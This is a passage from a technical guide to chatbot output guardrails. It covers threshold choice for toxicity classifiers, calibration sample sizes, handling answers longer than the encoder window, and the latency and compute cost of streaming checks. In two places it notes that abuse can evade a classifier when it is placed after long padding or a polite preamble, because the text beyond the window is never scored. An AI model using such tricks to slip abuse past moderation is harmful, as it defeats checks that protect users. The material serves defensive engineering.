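where λ is the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. When 1% of texts are harmful and a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, OLMo-2-7B is the cheapest of the six general models, although it misses more than half of the harmful texts, because it raises the fewest false alarms. Its cost is 0.15 per text. But having no guardrail at all would cost only 0.01 × 10, or 0.10, so under these assumptions all six models do more harm than good. The benchmark includes harmless texts that researchers chose because they look harmful, so false alarms would probably be rarer in ordinary traffic. Still, a developer should make this calculation before adding a guardrail.

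### What other rules assume about costs

Most developers set the threshold by a simpler rule. When the score is a calibrated probability, each common rule implies a judgement about how bad it is to block harmless text compared with letting toxic text through, whether or not the developer intended it.

| Rule | Resulting threshold on the probability | Implied cost of a miss, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|
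| Default of 0.5 | 50% | 1 |
| Highest F1 | Half of the highest F1 | More for a worse classifier |
| Youden index | The base rate π | (1 − π) / π |
| Fixed false positive rate | Varies with the harmless texts | Varies |

LLM Guard and the guardrail from Arthur, which sells AI monitoring tools, both use a default threshold of 0.5. In its documentation, Arthur advises customers to search for a better threshold using an F1 score weighted to reflect their own ratio of toxic to harmless prompts. On its *toxic language* page, Guardrails AI also gives 0.5 as the default for its Detoxify check and reports that this value worked best in its experiments, but its other description of the check gives 0.25.

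A developer can choose the threshold that gives the highest F1, which is twice the number of toxic texts flagged, divided by the number of flagged texts plus the number of toxic texts. Flagging one more text that has probability p of being toxic adds 2p to the numerator, on average, and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if p is more than half of the current F1. A good classifier with a best F1 of 0.8 therefore gets a threshold of 40%, and a poor one with a best F1 of 0.2 gets 10%. This method allows more false alarms from the worse classifier, which is seldom what a developer wants.

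One rule picks the threshold that maximizes the **Youden index**, which is recall minus the false positive rate. The index doesn't depend on the base rate, so when 1% of texts are toxic, one miss counts as much as 99 false alarms. The rule gives the same result as a threshold of 0.5 on a score calibrated for data that is half toxic and half non-toxic.

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, used the Youden index to set thresholds for three toxicity guardrails trained on the same dataset. The thresholds still differed, at 0.37 for the guardrail built on GPT-2, 0.48 for the one built on BERT and 0.80 for the one built on Llama-3.1-8B. At 0.48, the BERT guardrail had a recall of 86% and a precision of 93% on 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts. Those figures imply a false positive rate of 6%, so precision would fall to about 13% if only 1% of texts were harmful.

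They also looked for a threshold that would miss no harmful texts. For BERT it was 0.13, which flagged all 100 harmful texts but also 59 of the 100 harmless ones, lowering precision to 63%. Catching all 100 is weak evidence that a threshold will catch every harmful text in a larger set. In a set of 10,000 harmful texts, this one would have missed some that scored between 0.002 and 0.070.

### Cut-offs in published research

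Researchers have used toxicity thresholds ranging from 0.1 to 0.9. Yan and colleagues used 0.1 for Detoxify, following WildChat. *BEAVER* (2025), which presents a tool for verifying how likely a language model is to break a rule, used 0.5. *Toxicity Begets Toxicity* (2025), a study of political podcasts, used a Perspective score of 0.7. *@GrokSet* (2026), a collection of social media exchanges with the chatbot Grok, used 0.9 for Detoxify's toxicity label but 0.6 for obscenity.

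The podcast study is one of the few that tested its choice of threshold. GPT-4o labeled 86% of the segments with Perspective scores above 0.7 as toxic, and the study concluded that the threshold was reasonable. The test covered only those segments, so it can't show how many toxic segments scored below 0.7 or whether 0.6 would have been better.

The effect of the threshold depends on how many texts score near it. When *BEAVER* moved Detoxify's threshold from 0.4 to 0.8, the number of prompts it classed as risky changed by at most 42 out of 318 for any language model. Small samples can be more sensitive. Of the roughly 3,700 tweets Vidgen and colleagues collected that were sent to the candidate Ivan Lewis, ten scored above 0.7 on Perspective but only two above 0.8, so the choice of threshold also changed when the abuse appeared to happen. Vidgen and colleagues recommend adding up calibrated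 probabilities instead of counting texts above a threshold. Fifty tweets with a 20% probability each then count as ten toxic tweets, whereas a threshold of 0.5 would count none. This works for estimating how much abuse there is, but a guardrail still has to classify each text.

### Recall at a fixed false positive rate

A developer may find it easier to name a tolerable false positive rate, such as 1% of harmless replies, than to decide how many false positives are as bad as one missed toxic reply. The developer can then score a set of harmless texts and choose the lowest threshold that flags no more than 1% of them. *CrisisFake* (2026), which tests detectors of AI-written text, selects the threshold on one corpus and applies it unchanged to another. It reports when no threshold meets the limit.

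The recall that remains depends heavily on which harmless texts the developer uses. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, tested guard models on three sets of harmful prompts. The harmless prompts were either 500 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset or 250 XSTest prompts that look harmful but aren't, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The table gives the range of recall across the three harmful sets when 1% of the harmless prompts trigger a flag.

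| Guard model | Recall with ordinary harmless prompts | Recall with harmful-looking ones |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 1.00 | 0.98–0.99 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.94–0.99 | 0.87–0.93 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.80–0.95 | 0.15–0.31 |

The harmful prompts are the same in both columns. ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google, gives many of the harmful-looking XSTest prompts high scores, so keeping the false positive rate at 1% requires a threshold that most harmful prompts don't reach. If a developer kept the threshold set on the ordinary prompts, recall would stay high, but the false positive rate on the XSTest prompts would rise well above 1%.

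ShieldGemma had a high AUC of 0.94 over the whole test, but its recall at 1% false positives was 0.30. AUC averages over all thresholds, including many that would flag a third or half of all harmless text. Llorente-Saguer therefore recommends that researchers report recall at a low false positive rate alongside AUC and state which harmless texts they used. The exact figures are uncertain because 1% of 250 prompts is only two or three, but ShieldGemma's drop is too large to be explained by the small sample. WildGuard's near-perfect results suggest that harmless prompts that look harmful can be separated from harmful ones. The test covered dangerous requests, not toxicity.

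Some models can't reach a low false positive rate without losing nearly all their recall, because they give too many texts the same top score. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compared a guard model that gives its verdict immediately with one that writes out its reasoning first. The immediate model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.3%, which temperature scaling cut to 1.5%. The reasoning model put 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1. If 3% of harmless texts score exactly 1, any threshold flags either all of them or none. At a false positive rate of 1%, the reasoning model kept only about a tenth of its recall.

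Averaging several runs can break such ties. In *ConformalGuard* (2026), which sets thresholds for language models that act as classifiers, a single run of GPT-4o lost too much recall at a strict false positive limit. Averaging three runs brought recall back to 73% at a false positive rate of 0.5%.

### Two thresholds with human review between them

A guardrail can also block the texts with the highest scores, pass those with the lowest and send the rest to a person. If a review costs C_R and the reviewer is always right, review has a lower expected cost than passing a text when p is above C_R / C_FN, and a lower expected cost than blocking it when p is below 1 − C_R / C_FP. Suppose a review costs 1 unit, a false alarm (C_FP) 10 and a miss (C_FN) 50. People should then review texts whose probability of being toxic is between 2% and 90%. Without reviewers, the cost rule would put a single threshold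 at 17%.

Sending uncertain verdicts to human reviewers helps more when the classifier's mistakes fall in the middle range of scores. *Safety-Flag* simulated sending reviewers the half of the texts with the least confident verdicts. For Qwen2.5-32B, the error rate was 13.6% on all texts and 4.4% on the remaining half. For OLMo-2-7B, it fell only from 32% to 25%, because that model makes many of its mistakes with high confidence. Temperature scaling wouldn't help, since it doesn't change which verdicts are the least confident.

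Coral Project's *Toxic Comments* describes commenting software that warns writers when their comment scores above 0.8 on Perspective and lets them revise it. If the new version still exceeds the threshold, the software holds it for a moderator. That delay is acceptable in a comment section, but a chatbot's user expects an answer within seconds. A chatbot developer would more likely send replies with mid-range scores to a slower, more accurate model, or show those replies and have people review them later.

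### How many harmless texts a threshold needs

The results for ShieldGemma show why a developer should set the threshold using the product's own traffic. A public benchmark has a different base rate and different harmless texts, and often a different definition of toxicity, especially if its labels come from another classifier's cut-off.

Keeping the chance of flagging a harmless reply to at most 1% requires at least 99 harmless replies to set the threshold. If the threshold is just above the highest score among 99 randomly chosen harmless replies, the next harmless reply can be flagged only if it scores higher than all of them. If it comes from the same source, it is equally likely to hold any rank among the 100, so the chance of that is at most 1 in 100. By the same argument, a target of 0.1% requires at least 999 harmless replies. Conformal calibration, the method in *ConformalGuard*,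 is based on this reasoning.

The guarantee is an average over many possible samples, and a single sample of 99 can be unlucky. About one time in seven, the true false positive rate would be above 2%. More texts give better control:

| Target false positive rate | Bare minimum | Enough for 10 false alarms | Enough for 100 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

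With ten false alarms in the sample, the true rate is likely to be between about 0.5 and 1.8 times the target. With 100 false alarms, it is likely to be within about 20% of the target.

A developer can find the threshold that flags about 1% of harmless replies without labeling every text. They can score 10,000 random replies, sort them from highest to lowest score, and label them from the top until they have found 100 harmless ones. If about 1% of all replies are toxic, this takes roughly 200 labels at most, and counting the remaining replies as harmless introduces little error. The sample should contain whole replies, because false alarms build up when a guardrail splits a long reply into windows. Even when the overall false-alarm rate is 1%, the rate can be much higher for replies that name an identity group.

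Recall is harder to measure because toxic replies are rare. If 1% of replies are toxic, a random sample needs about 10,000 labels to include 100 toxic ones. Sampling evenly across the range of scores, as Vidgen and colleagues did, finds more toxic texts for the same number of labels, but the developer then needs to weight each score band by its share of real traffic to estimate recall correctly.

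### When to reset the threshold

Even a large sample doesn't protect against changes in traffic. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a guardrail for AI agents that compares texts for similarity. One threshold raised no false alarms on 192 harmless replies from each of two language models, which made a false positive rate above 1.6% unlikely for later replies from the same source. When the researchers changed the wording of the requests and the format of the source documents, the same threshold flagged 7.8% of harmless replies from one model and 35.9% from the other. For the first model, it also caught only one of 19 harmful replies, while the guardrail's original threshold caught 11.

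*ConformalGuard* advises developers to rescore harmless texts and set a new threshold after any change to the classifier or its prompt. It also advises them to reject a classifier if its recall is too low at the target false positive rate. The scores of harmless replies can also change when the chatbot gets a new language model or system prompt, or when it is used in another language or by a new group of users, so developers should check the threshold again after each of these changes.

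Between such changes, a rise in the share of replies flagged each day can serve as a warning. The rise could come from more toxic replies or from more false positives, and labelling a sample of the flagged replies will show which. An increase in toxic replies doesn't affect a threshold based on a fixed false positive rate, but it does affect one based on costs. If the share of toxic replies from the children's tutor rose from 0.1% to 1%, perhaps because users had found a way to elicit them, the raw threshold would have to fall from 0.95 to 0.66.

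## Reading outputs longer than the classifier's window

A threshold applies only to text the classifier has processed, but chatbots often write more than an encoder classifier can process in one pass. RoBERTa's window is 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words of English.

The limit comes from how RoBERTa represents word order. Its layers would otherwise treat a text as an unordered collection of tokens, so the network adds a learned vector to each token to mark its position. Facebook AI trained these vectors for only 512 positions. The tokenizer adds a marker at each end of the text, which leaves 510 positions for the text itself.

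Software usually truncates a longer text, keeping the first 510 tokens and discarding the rest before the encoder runs. The classifier therefore scores only about the first quarter of a 2,000-token answer. The score looks like any other, but an insult in the last paragraph can't affect it. A user could exploit this by asking the chatbot to open with a long, polite introduction.

### Two cases of truncation

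Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, tested safeguards for chatbots that answer biology questions, including Granite Guardian HAP 38M, IBM's small classifier for hate, abuse and profanity. The classifier scored 1,736 texts, each containing a prompt and a model's answer. Of these, 1,042 (60%) reached the 512-token limit and had their ends cut off. If the prompt comes first, the missing text is from the answer.

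Truncation also made the classifier's failure hard to explain. Some of the questions came in matched sets on the same topic at different levels of risk, and at Mahato's chosen thresholds, the classifier treated the risky and harmless ones alike. At least one text in every matched pair was truncated, so Mahato could not tell whether the классifier failed because of truncation or because toxicity classifiers aren't designed to recognise dangerous biology.

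Perspective had a much shorter limit. In *Hacker's Paradise* (2023), Talas and Hutchings scored song lyrics from a cybercrime forum and found that the service accepted requests of up to 20 kilobytes but processed only the first 501 characters, about 80 to 90 words. They reported this to Google as a bug and warned that people could hide abuse by putting padding before it. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective's published documentation omits the limit.

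The limit matters little for short website comments, but a 400-word chatbot answer would get a score based on only about its first fifth. If the limit still applied in 2026, the archived Perspective scores for long texts also reflect only their openings.

### Splitting an answer into windows

The simplest remedy is to cut the answer into separate chunks. The guardrail tokenizes the whole answer without truncation, divides it into chunks of up to 510 tokens, adds the start and end markers to each chunk and scores each one. A 2,000-token answer becomes three chunks of 510 tokens and one of 470. The classifier processes every token, but a cut can fall in the middle of a sentence, leaving "You are a complete" at the end of one chunk and "idiot" at the start of the next.

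Overlapping windows reduce this problem, because each window starts before the previous one ends. The distance between the starts of neighbouring windows is the stride. For a text of T tokens, a window of L tokens and a stride of S, where T is larger than L,

number of windows = ⌈(T − L) / S⌉ + 1

The brackets mean rounding up. Stefan and Nisioi (2026), in *SG-UniBuc-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, used this method with RoBERTa and a stride of 256 to detect evasive answers in political interviews. For a 2,000-token answer and windows of 510 tokens, (2,000 − 510) / 256 is 5.8, which rounds up to 6, so the guardrail needs seven windows:

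| Window | Tokens it covers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1–510 |
| 2 | 257–766 |
| 3 | 513–1,022 |
| 4 | 769–1,278 |
| 5 | 1,025–1,534 |
| 6 | 1,281–1,790 |
| 7 | 1,537–2,000 |

Neighbouring full windows share 254 tokens, so any passage of up to 255 tokens fits entirely within at least one window. Most tokens appear in two windows, but the first 256 and the last 210 appear in only one.

Each window needs its own start marker, because the classifier calculates its scores from that marker's vector. Stefan and Nisioi left the marker out after the first window, but they also trained their system that way. Every text used to train a ready-made toxicity classifier had the marker.

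### Scoring sentence by sentence

LLM Guard and Guardrails AI can both score each sentence separately. Few sentences exceed 510 tokens, apart from code or tables that the software treats as a single sentence, so truncation is rare. Sentences are also closer in length to the website comments in the classifier's training data than a full 510-token window is.

This method also shows which part of the answer is toxic. Guardrails AI's *Toxic Language LLM* (2026), the check that prompts a language model, can remove the toxic sentences and keep the rest. In its full-text mode, any toxicity makes the whole answer fail. Removing single sentences can make an answer confusing, though. For example, if the guardrail deletes a quoted insult but keeps the next sentence, "No decent person talks like that", readers may not know what "that" refers to.

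Besides losing context, scoring by sentence gives the classifier many more chances to make a mistake. At 25 tokens per sentence, a 2,000-token answer contains 80 sentences.

### Encoders with longer windows

A longer window avoids splitting the output. ModernBERT, a newer encoder, was trained on sequences of up to 8,192 tokens, so it can read a 2,000-token answer in one pass and return one score.

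Moving Unitary's classifier to ModernBERT requires training the new encoder on toxicity labels, because the classifier's weights fit only RoBERTa. The comments usually used for this training are short. The software's settings may also impose a lower limit than the encoder does. *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (Khan and Allan Kevin T, 2026) studies Laya, a ModernBERT-based model that answers multiple-choice questions about a text. By default, its public English release reads only 512 tokens, including the question and answer options. A developer can raise the limit by changing one setting, but the model may still make poor use of the extra text.

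### The mean and the maximum

A guardrail that splits an answer into windows has to turn several scores into one decision. Taking the mean dilutes the effect of a single toxic sentence, and more harmless text dilutes it further. Suppose an insult near the start of the 2,000-token answer gives the first window a score of 0.96, and the other six windows score 0.02 each. The mean is 0.15, so the answer would pass at either of the default thresholds described earlier, 0.25 and 0.5.

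The maximum stays at 0.96 however long the answer is, so it suits a policy of blocking any answer that contains an abusive sentence. But a single mistakenly high score will also block a harmless answer.

Stefan and Nisioi compared similar rules, but they combined the windows' vectors before classification rather than the scores afterwards. For each of the 1,024 numbers in a vector, their preferred method kept the highest value from any window. On the simpler of their two tasks, this gave a macro-F1 of 0.70, against 0.68 for averaging the vectors and 0.67 for using only the first window. The gaps are small, partly because 71% of the texts fitted into one window, so the choice of rule made no difference for them. A developer can't safely apply this method to a ready-made toxicity classifier without further training, because the scoring layer was trained on vectors from single texts, not composites.

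### How false alarms grow with length

Suppose each window of a harmless answer has a probability f of scoring above the threshold. The probability that one window passes is 1 − f. If errors in different windows are independent, all n windows pass with probability (1 − f)^n. Under the maximum rule, the probability of at least one false alarm is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^n

With a false positive rate of 1% per window, seven windows give 1 − 0.99^7, or 6.8%. Solving the formula for f gives the rate per window that would keep the total at F:

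f = 1 − (1 − F)^(1/n)

For a total of 1% over seven windows, f has to be about 0.14%. The table shows the results of both formulas for the three ways of splitting a 2,000-token answer.

| Method | Pieces | Total at 1% per piece | Rate per piece for a total of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate chunks | 4 | 3.9% | 0.25% |
| Overlapping windows | 7 | 6.8% | 0.14% |
| Sentences | 80 | 55% | 0.013% |

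The rows show how strict each decision has to become. Reaching a lower false-positive rate per piece means raising the threshold, which lowers recall. The rows don't show what would happen at one fixed threshold, since a classifier may flag a smaller share of harmless sentences than of harmless 510-token windows.

Errors in neighbouring windows are rarely independent. If every window has the same 1% error rate, the combined rate for seven windows can range from 1%, when the errors always occur together, to 7%, when they never do. The 6.8% figure is therefore close to the worst case.

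False alarms in different windows are dependent partly because the windows overlap. Suppose every false alarm comes from a short harmless phrase that raises the score of any window containing it. A phrase in the middle of the answer then triggers two windows, but the guardrail blocks the answer only once. The answer's false-alarm rate therefore depends on how likely such a phrase is to occur anywhere in the 2,000 tokens. If it occurs in 1% of 510-token stretches, the rate is about 2,000/510 × 1%, or 3.9%, the same as for four separate chunks. Under this assumption, overlap adds computing time but doesn't increase the false-alarm rate.

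False alarms can also cluster by subject. A harmless essay on the history of racist language may trigger false alarms in all seven windows, while a long recipe triggers none. If the same 1% of answers accounted for every false alarm, the rate per answer would stay at 1%, and a limit of 0.14% per window would lower recall unnecessarily.

A developer can set the threshold from the highest window score in each of a sample of complete harmless answers, which avoids having to guess how correlated the errors are across windows. The sample should have the same mix of lengths as real traffic. Even then, long answers may account for a large share of the false alarms. If 90% of harmless answers need one window and 10% need seven, independent errors at 1% per window would cause 1.6% of harmless answers to be flagged, and 43% of those would be long answers. Setting separate thresholds for short and long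 answers can make their false alarm rates more equal.

### Top-k pooling

Top-k pooling averages the k highest window scores. It gives the maximum when k = 1 and the mean when k equals the number of windows. In the three invented answers below, any window not mentioned scores 0.02.

| Answer with seven overlapping windows | Mean | Maximum | Average of top two |
|---|---|---|---|
| An insult in the middle, two windows at 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
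| An insult in the opening, one window at 0.96 | 0.15 | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| A harmless phrase misread in one window, at 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.80 | 0.41 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the top-two rule flags the insult in the middle and ignores the harmless phrase. Neither the mean nor the maximum does both. But the top-two rule misses the insult in the opening, because only one window covers the first 256 tokens. Scoring the opening and the ending again as separate short windows would fix this. The rule also flags a harmless phrase if it scores high in both windows that contain it.

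In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect conversations about chemical, biological and similar weapons. Probes are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. To reduce false alarms from isolated technical terms, the researchers used top-k pooling, averaging the scores of the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows. At a false positive rate of 1%, recall improved by 35.55% relative to strong earlier probes.

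Besides the switch to top-k pooling, the training also penalised uneven scores in harmless conversations. The windows moved forward one token at a time, so the top eight windows could all come from a passage of 23 tokens. The weapons conversations averaged about 3,000 tokens, and He and colleagues found much smaller gains over the same kind of probe on more general conversations of about 300 tokens. Toxicity may need a smaller k, because a single insult can make an answer toxic, while instructions for making a weapon usually take many sentences.

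### A split quotation and a distant insult

Suppose a chatbot writes a history lesson that quotes a politician's racist remark and then says, "This lie helped to cause a massacre." Scoring each sentence alone always separates the quotation from the sentence that condemns it, and scoring separate chunks sometimes does. With overlapping windows, at least one window contains both sentences if they total no more than 255 tokens.

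The maximum rule can cancel this benefit. Another window may end just after the quotation and score 0.9, causing the guardrail to block the answer even though the window with both sentences scores 0.2. Before acting on a high score, a guardrail could centre a new window on the flagged passage and score it again. The classifier may still flag the passage wrongly, since moderation services tend to over-flag replies that condemn hate.

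An insult that depends on earlier text causes the opposite error. Suppose an answer explains how ticks live off their hosts and later says, "The family next door is just the same." Each passage is harmless by itself. If the text from the start of the tick passage to the end of the insult is at most 255 tokens long, one of the overlapping windows will contain both. If it is longer than 510 tokens, none will, and for lengths in between, it depends on where the window boundaries fall. When no window contains both, every score can be low, so neither taking the maximum nor top-k pooling would help. The guardrail needs an encoder with a longer window or a guard model that reads the whole answer.

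Sometimes the earlier text is in the user's prompt. Adding the prompt to every window supplies that context but leaves less room for the answer. With a 300-token prompt, about 210 tokens remain, so a 2,000-token answer would need ten separate chunks instead of four. A classifier trained on single comments also isn't trained to distinguish the prompt from the answer, so it may flag a polite answer because the user swore.

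### Where in a text the evidence lies

Khan and Allan Kevin T hid a short passage in documents of 1,800 tokens to measure the effect of its position. The passage determined the correct answer to a question about, for example, sentiment or urgency, and the rest was office boilerplate about things like room bookings. When the passage lay beyond the window, the released version of Laya was right 26.4% of the time, about the same as random guessing (27.0%). Its average confidence was 0.57 whether the passage was inside or outside the window, so developers can't use low confidence to detect truncation. They can detect it reliably by counting the tokens before scoring.

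Even with a longer window, accuracy depended on where the passage appeared. With a window of 2,048 tokens, which covered the whole document, accuracy was 60.5% when the passage came first but 38.4% when just 100 tokens of boilerplate came before it. In a separate test with documents of about 600 tokens, also read in full, accuracy was 58% for passages at the start, 35% in the middle and 42% at the end.

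Further training on long documents made the model much less sensitive to position. Its accuracy was 84% when the passage came first and 74% when it followed 100 tokens of boilerplate. But this version had trained on inputs of at most 1,024 tokens, and its accuracy was only 53% when the passage began at token 1,000 or 1,500. Its advantage over a version trained on short texts also disappeared when the surrounding text resembled the passages the model had to judge. That is a concern for chatbot answers, where an insult may appear among other sentences about people.

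For the released model, splitting the document worked better than enlarging the window. Khan and Allan Kevin T scored windows of 312 tokens with a stride of 156 and kept the answer from the most confident window. Accuracy was 40%, compared with 28% for truncation and 33% for a single window of 2,048 tokens. Dropping the middle of the document gave at most 34%. These results are some reason to prefer short windows for a classifier trained only on short comments. The researchers didn't test splitting on the version trained on long documents.

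These tasks differ from toxicity detection. A document with one urgent sentence among pages of boilerplate may reasonably seem routine as a whole, but an answer with one racial slur among pages of polite advice may still be unacceptable. The effect of truncation should also apply to toxicity classifiers, because no classifier can use text it doesn't receive, but the percentages for passages inside the window may not apply.

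Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, tested how well general language models, instead of encoders, detect toxicity, offensive language and hate speech. They mixed harmful and harmless sentences at random into numbered lists of 600 to 6,000 tokens and asked three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to list the harmful ones. Recall fell as the lists grew. The models generally found harmful sentences most reliably at the beginning of a list, and open abuse more reliably than implicit abuse.

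Giving the models one sentence at a time raised recall but caused many false alarms. Llama 3 caught 98% of the toxic sentences in a Jigsaw dataset this way, but only 28% of the sentences it flagged were toxic. These figures imply that it flagged about 30% of the harmless sentences. At that rate, if errors were independent, 97% of harmless ten-sentence answers would contain at least one flagged sentence. Precision could be higher in lists of 600 to 1,500 tokens than for single sentences, so the surrounding text seems to have made the models more selective as well as less sensitive.

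Neither experiment tested a RoBERTa-type toxicity classifier on long, coherent chatbot answers, which many guardrails have to check. Researchers could test this directly by inserting toxic sentences at the start, middle and end of real answers. They could then compare truncating the answer, splitting it into chunks, overlapping windows or single sentences, and using an encoder with a longer window. For a fair comparison, each method would need a threshold that flags the same share of whole harmless answers. The test should also include answers that become hateful only over several paragraphs, because using only inserted toxic sentences would favour scoring by sentence.

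## The delay and computing cost of checking outputs

Splitting a long answer into windows lets a small classifier read all of it, but the classifier then has to run several times while the user waits. Four quantities describe the cost:

- Time per call is how long the classifier takes to score one piece of text.
- Time to first text is how long the user waits before anything appears.
- Total time is how long it takes for the whole answer to appear.
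- Computing cost is how much work the hardware does, which depends on the size of the classifier and the number of tokens it reads.

Vendors tend to quote a classifier's time per call, which is a poor guide to the delay users see or the total computing cost. A classifier that takes 36 milliseconds per call can delay the first words by 40 seconds if the guardrail waits for a complete answer.

### Three ways to schedule the check

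The simplest guardrail holds back the whole answer, checks it once and then shows it. With a second kind, the language model writes a sentence, stops while the classifier scores it, and continues if the sentence passes. With a third kind, the language model keeps writing into a hidden buffer while the classifier scores the previous sentence, and the user sees each sentence once it has passed.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, built a guard model with 4 billion parameters for the third arrangement and gave formulas for all three. Let N be the number of tokens in the answer, v the number of tokens the language model writes per second, M the number of chunks and D the time per check. The total times are:

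finished answer = N/v + D

pausing at each chunk = N/v + M × D

checking alongside = N/v + (M − 1) × Δ + D, where Δ = max(0, D − (N/M)/v)

Here (N/M)/v is the time to write one chunk, so Δ is how much longer a check takes than writing the next chunk. If checks are faster than writing, Δ is zero and only the last check adds delay, because no writing is left to overlap with it.

Their average answer had 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and a check took 36 milliseconds. The chunks are short because the software cuts at commas as well as sentence ends. At an assumed 50 tokens per second, the language model needs 3.2 seconds to write the answer, or 0.2 seconds per chunk. With one check of the finished answer, the total is 3.2 + 0.036, or 3.24 seconds. If the model pauses while each chunk is checked, the total is 3.2 + 16 × 0.036, or 3.78 seconds. If the model keeps writing during the checks, the total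 is 3.24 seconds, because each check ends before the next chunk is ready and only the last one adds time.

The table also includes a 2,000-token answer split into 200 chunks. It leaves out the time the language model needs to read the prompt, which is the same in every row.

| Arrangement | First text, 160 tokens | Total, 160 tokens | First text, 2,000 tokens | Total, 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
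| No check | 0.02 s | 3.20 s | 0.02 s | 40.00 s |
| Finished answer | 3.24 s | 3.24 s | 40.04 s | 40.04 s |
| Pausing at each chunk | 0.24 s | 3.78 s | 0.24 s | 47.20 s |
| Checking alongside | 0.24 s | 3.24 s | 0.24 s | 40.04 s |

For the long answer, checking at the end and checking alongside take the same total time, but the user waits 40 seconds for any text when the check comes at the end and only a quarter of a second when it runs alongside. Pausing adds 7.2 seconds to the total. A human reader might not notice, because people read about four words a second and the text would still arrive at more than 30 words a second. The extra time matters more when another program is waiting for the complete answer.

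The long-answer figures are based on every check taking 36 milliseconds. That is optimistic for a guard that rereads the whole answer at each check, because the text keeps growing. SentGuard was trained on inputs of at most 2,048 tokens, so a 2,000-token answer would barely fit within that length alongside its prompt. Yu and colleagues estimated the delays by replaying stored answers rather than running a live service, and they don't state which hardware the 36-millisecond figure comes from.

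### When the guard is too slow

Checking alongside generation works well only if a check takes less time than writing a chunk. SentGuard takes 36 milliseconds per check, so with ten-token chunks it can keep up with a language model that writes up to about 278 tokens per second (10 / 0.036). At 320 tokens per second, a chunk takes 31 milliseconds to write, so each check runs about 5 milliseconds over. For the 160-token answer, the formula gives a total delay of 107 milliseconds. Yu and colleagues report 102.5, apparently because they counted 14 overruns instead of 15.

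A guard falls steadily behind if each check takes longer than the language model takes to write a chunk. Suppose a check takes 300 milliseconds and the model writes a ten-token chunk every 200 milliseconds. Each chunk then adds 100 milliseconds to the backlog, so a 160-token answer finishes 1.8 seconds late and a 2,000-token answer finishes 20.2 seconds late. Doubling the chunk size to 20 tokens prevents the backlog because the guard then has 400 milliseconds for each check. Both answers then finish 0.3 seconds late, but the first text appears after 0.7 seconds instead of 0.5.

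Some guards check each token as the user sees it, with no buffer, so the user reads unchecked text if the guard is slow. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) measures this risk for its guard, StreamGuard, as the ratio of the guard's time per decision to the language model's time per token. If the ratio is below 1, a decision to block arrives before the next token appears. The largest StreamGuard, with 8 billion parameters, took 9.5 milliseconds per decision. The ratio was 0.97 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which took 9.8 milliseconds per token, and 0.10 with the 70-billion-parameter version, which took 99.2 milliseconds.

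At a ratio of 0.97, the guard is only slightly faster than the language model on average, so it can fall behind when a decision takes longer than usual. For ratios above 1, Kavumba and colleagues estimate how many extra tokens the language model writes while the guard makes one decision. At 1.5, they estimate one token. But a guard that has to judge every token in order would build up a backlog. At that ratio, it would have judged only about 667 tokens by the time the language model had written 1,000.

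### The cost of rereading

A guardrail that checks an answer repeatedly may read the same words many times. Suppose it scores everything written so far after every ten tokens of a 2,000-token answer. It reads 10 tokens, then 20, then 30, and so on up to 2,000:

10 + 20 + … + 2,000 = 10 × (200 × 201) / 2 = 201,000 tokens

If a guard rereads the whole answer so far after each new token, it processes about 20,000 tokens to check a 200-token answer, or about 100 times the answer's length. Doubling the length roughly quadruples the total. If the guard also reads a 300-token prompt at each check, it processes another 60,000 tokens.

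*From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) criticises LLM Guard and Guardrails AI for this kind of repeated reading. An encoder classifier can't avoid it by storing earlier computations, because each token's vector depends on the tokens both before and after it. Adding ten tokens changes all the existing vectors, so the encoder has to recompute them.

Fixed windows limit computation by capping how far back the classifier reads. The table compares several schedules for the same answer, excluding prompts and marker tokens.

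| What the classifier reads | Tokens read in total |
|---|---|
| Everything so far, every ten tokens | 201,000 |
| The latest 510 tokens, every ten tokens | 89,250 |
| The latest 100 tokens, every ten tokens | 19,550 |
| Seven overlapping windows, each once when full | 3,524 |
| Each token once, with stored results | 2,000 |

The overlapping windows from the previous section take little computation, but they make streaming jerky. At 50 tokens per second, the first window takes about ten seconds to fill, and each later one takes about five more. Classifying the latest 100 tokens after every chunk makes the display smoother, but it takes about six times as much computation, and the classifier does not receive any earlier text.

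Most guard models, like chatbots, process text from left to right, so later text doesn't change a token's vector. The guard can therefore store its intermediate results, called cached states, and process each token only once. Each new token still has to draw on the stored results for the earlier ones, so the work per token rises somewhat as the answer grows.

Caching helps less if the guard has to write a verdict after every chunk. The guard can skip that step with a token-level head, a small scoring layer that turns its vector for each new token directly into a judgement. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a streaming version of Qwen3Guard that uses such a head to judge each token as the chatbot writes it. StreamGuard also uses one, which outputs a score between 0 and 1.

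The streaming design is somewhat less accurate. In the comparison by Kavumba and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard averaged an F1 of 83.6% on six sets of chatbot replies when it read complete answers. Its streaming counterpart averaged 80.4%, and StreamGuard averaged 81.9%.

A rough calculation shows how much these choices matter for computing cost. A network does about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it processes, so parameters times tokens gives a crude measure of work. For a 70-billion-parameter language model writing 2,000 tokens:

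- a 4-billion-parameter guard that rereads everything every ten tokens does 5.7 times as much work as the language model;
- the same guard with cached states does about 6% as much;
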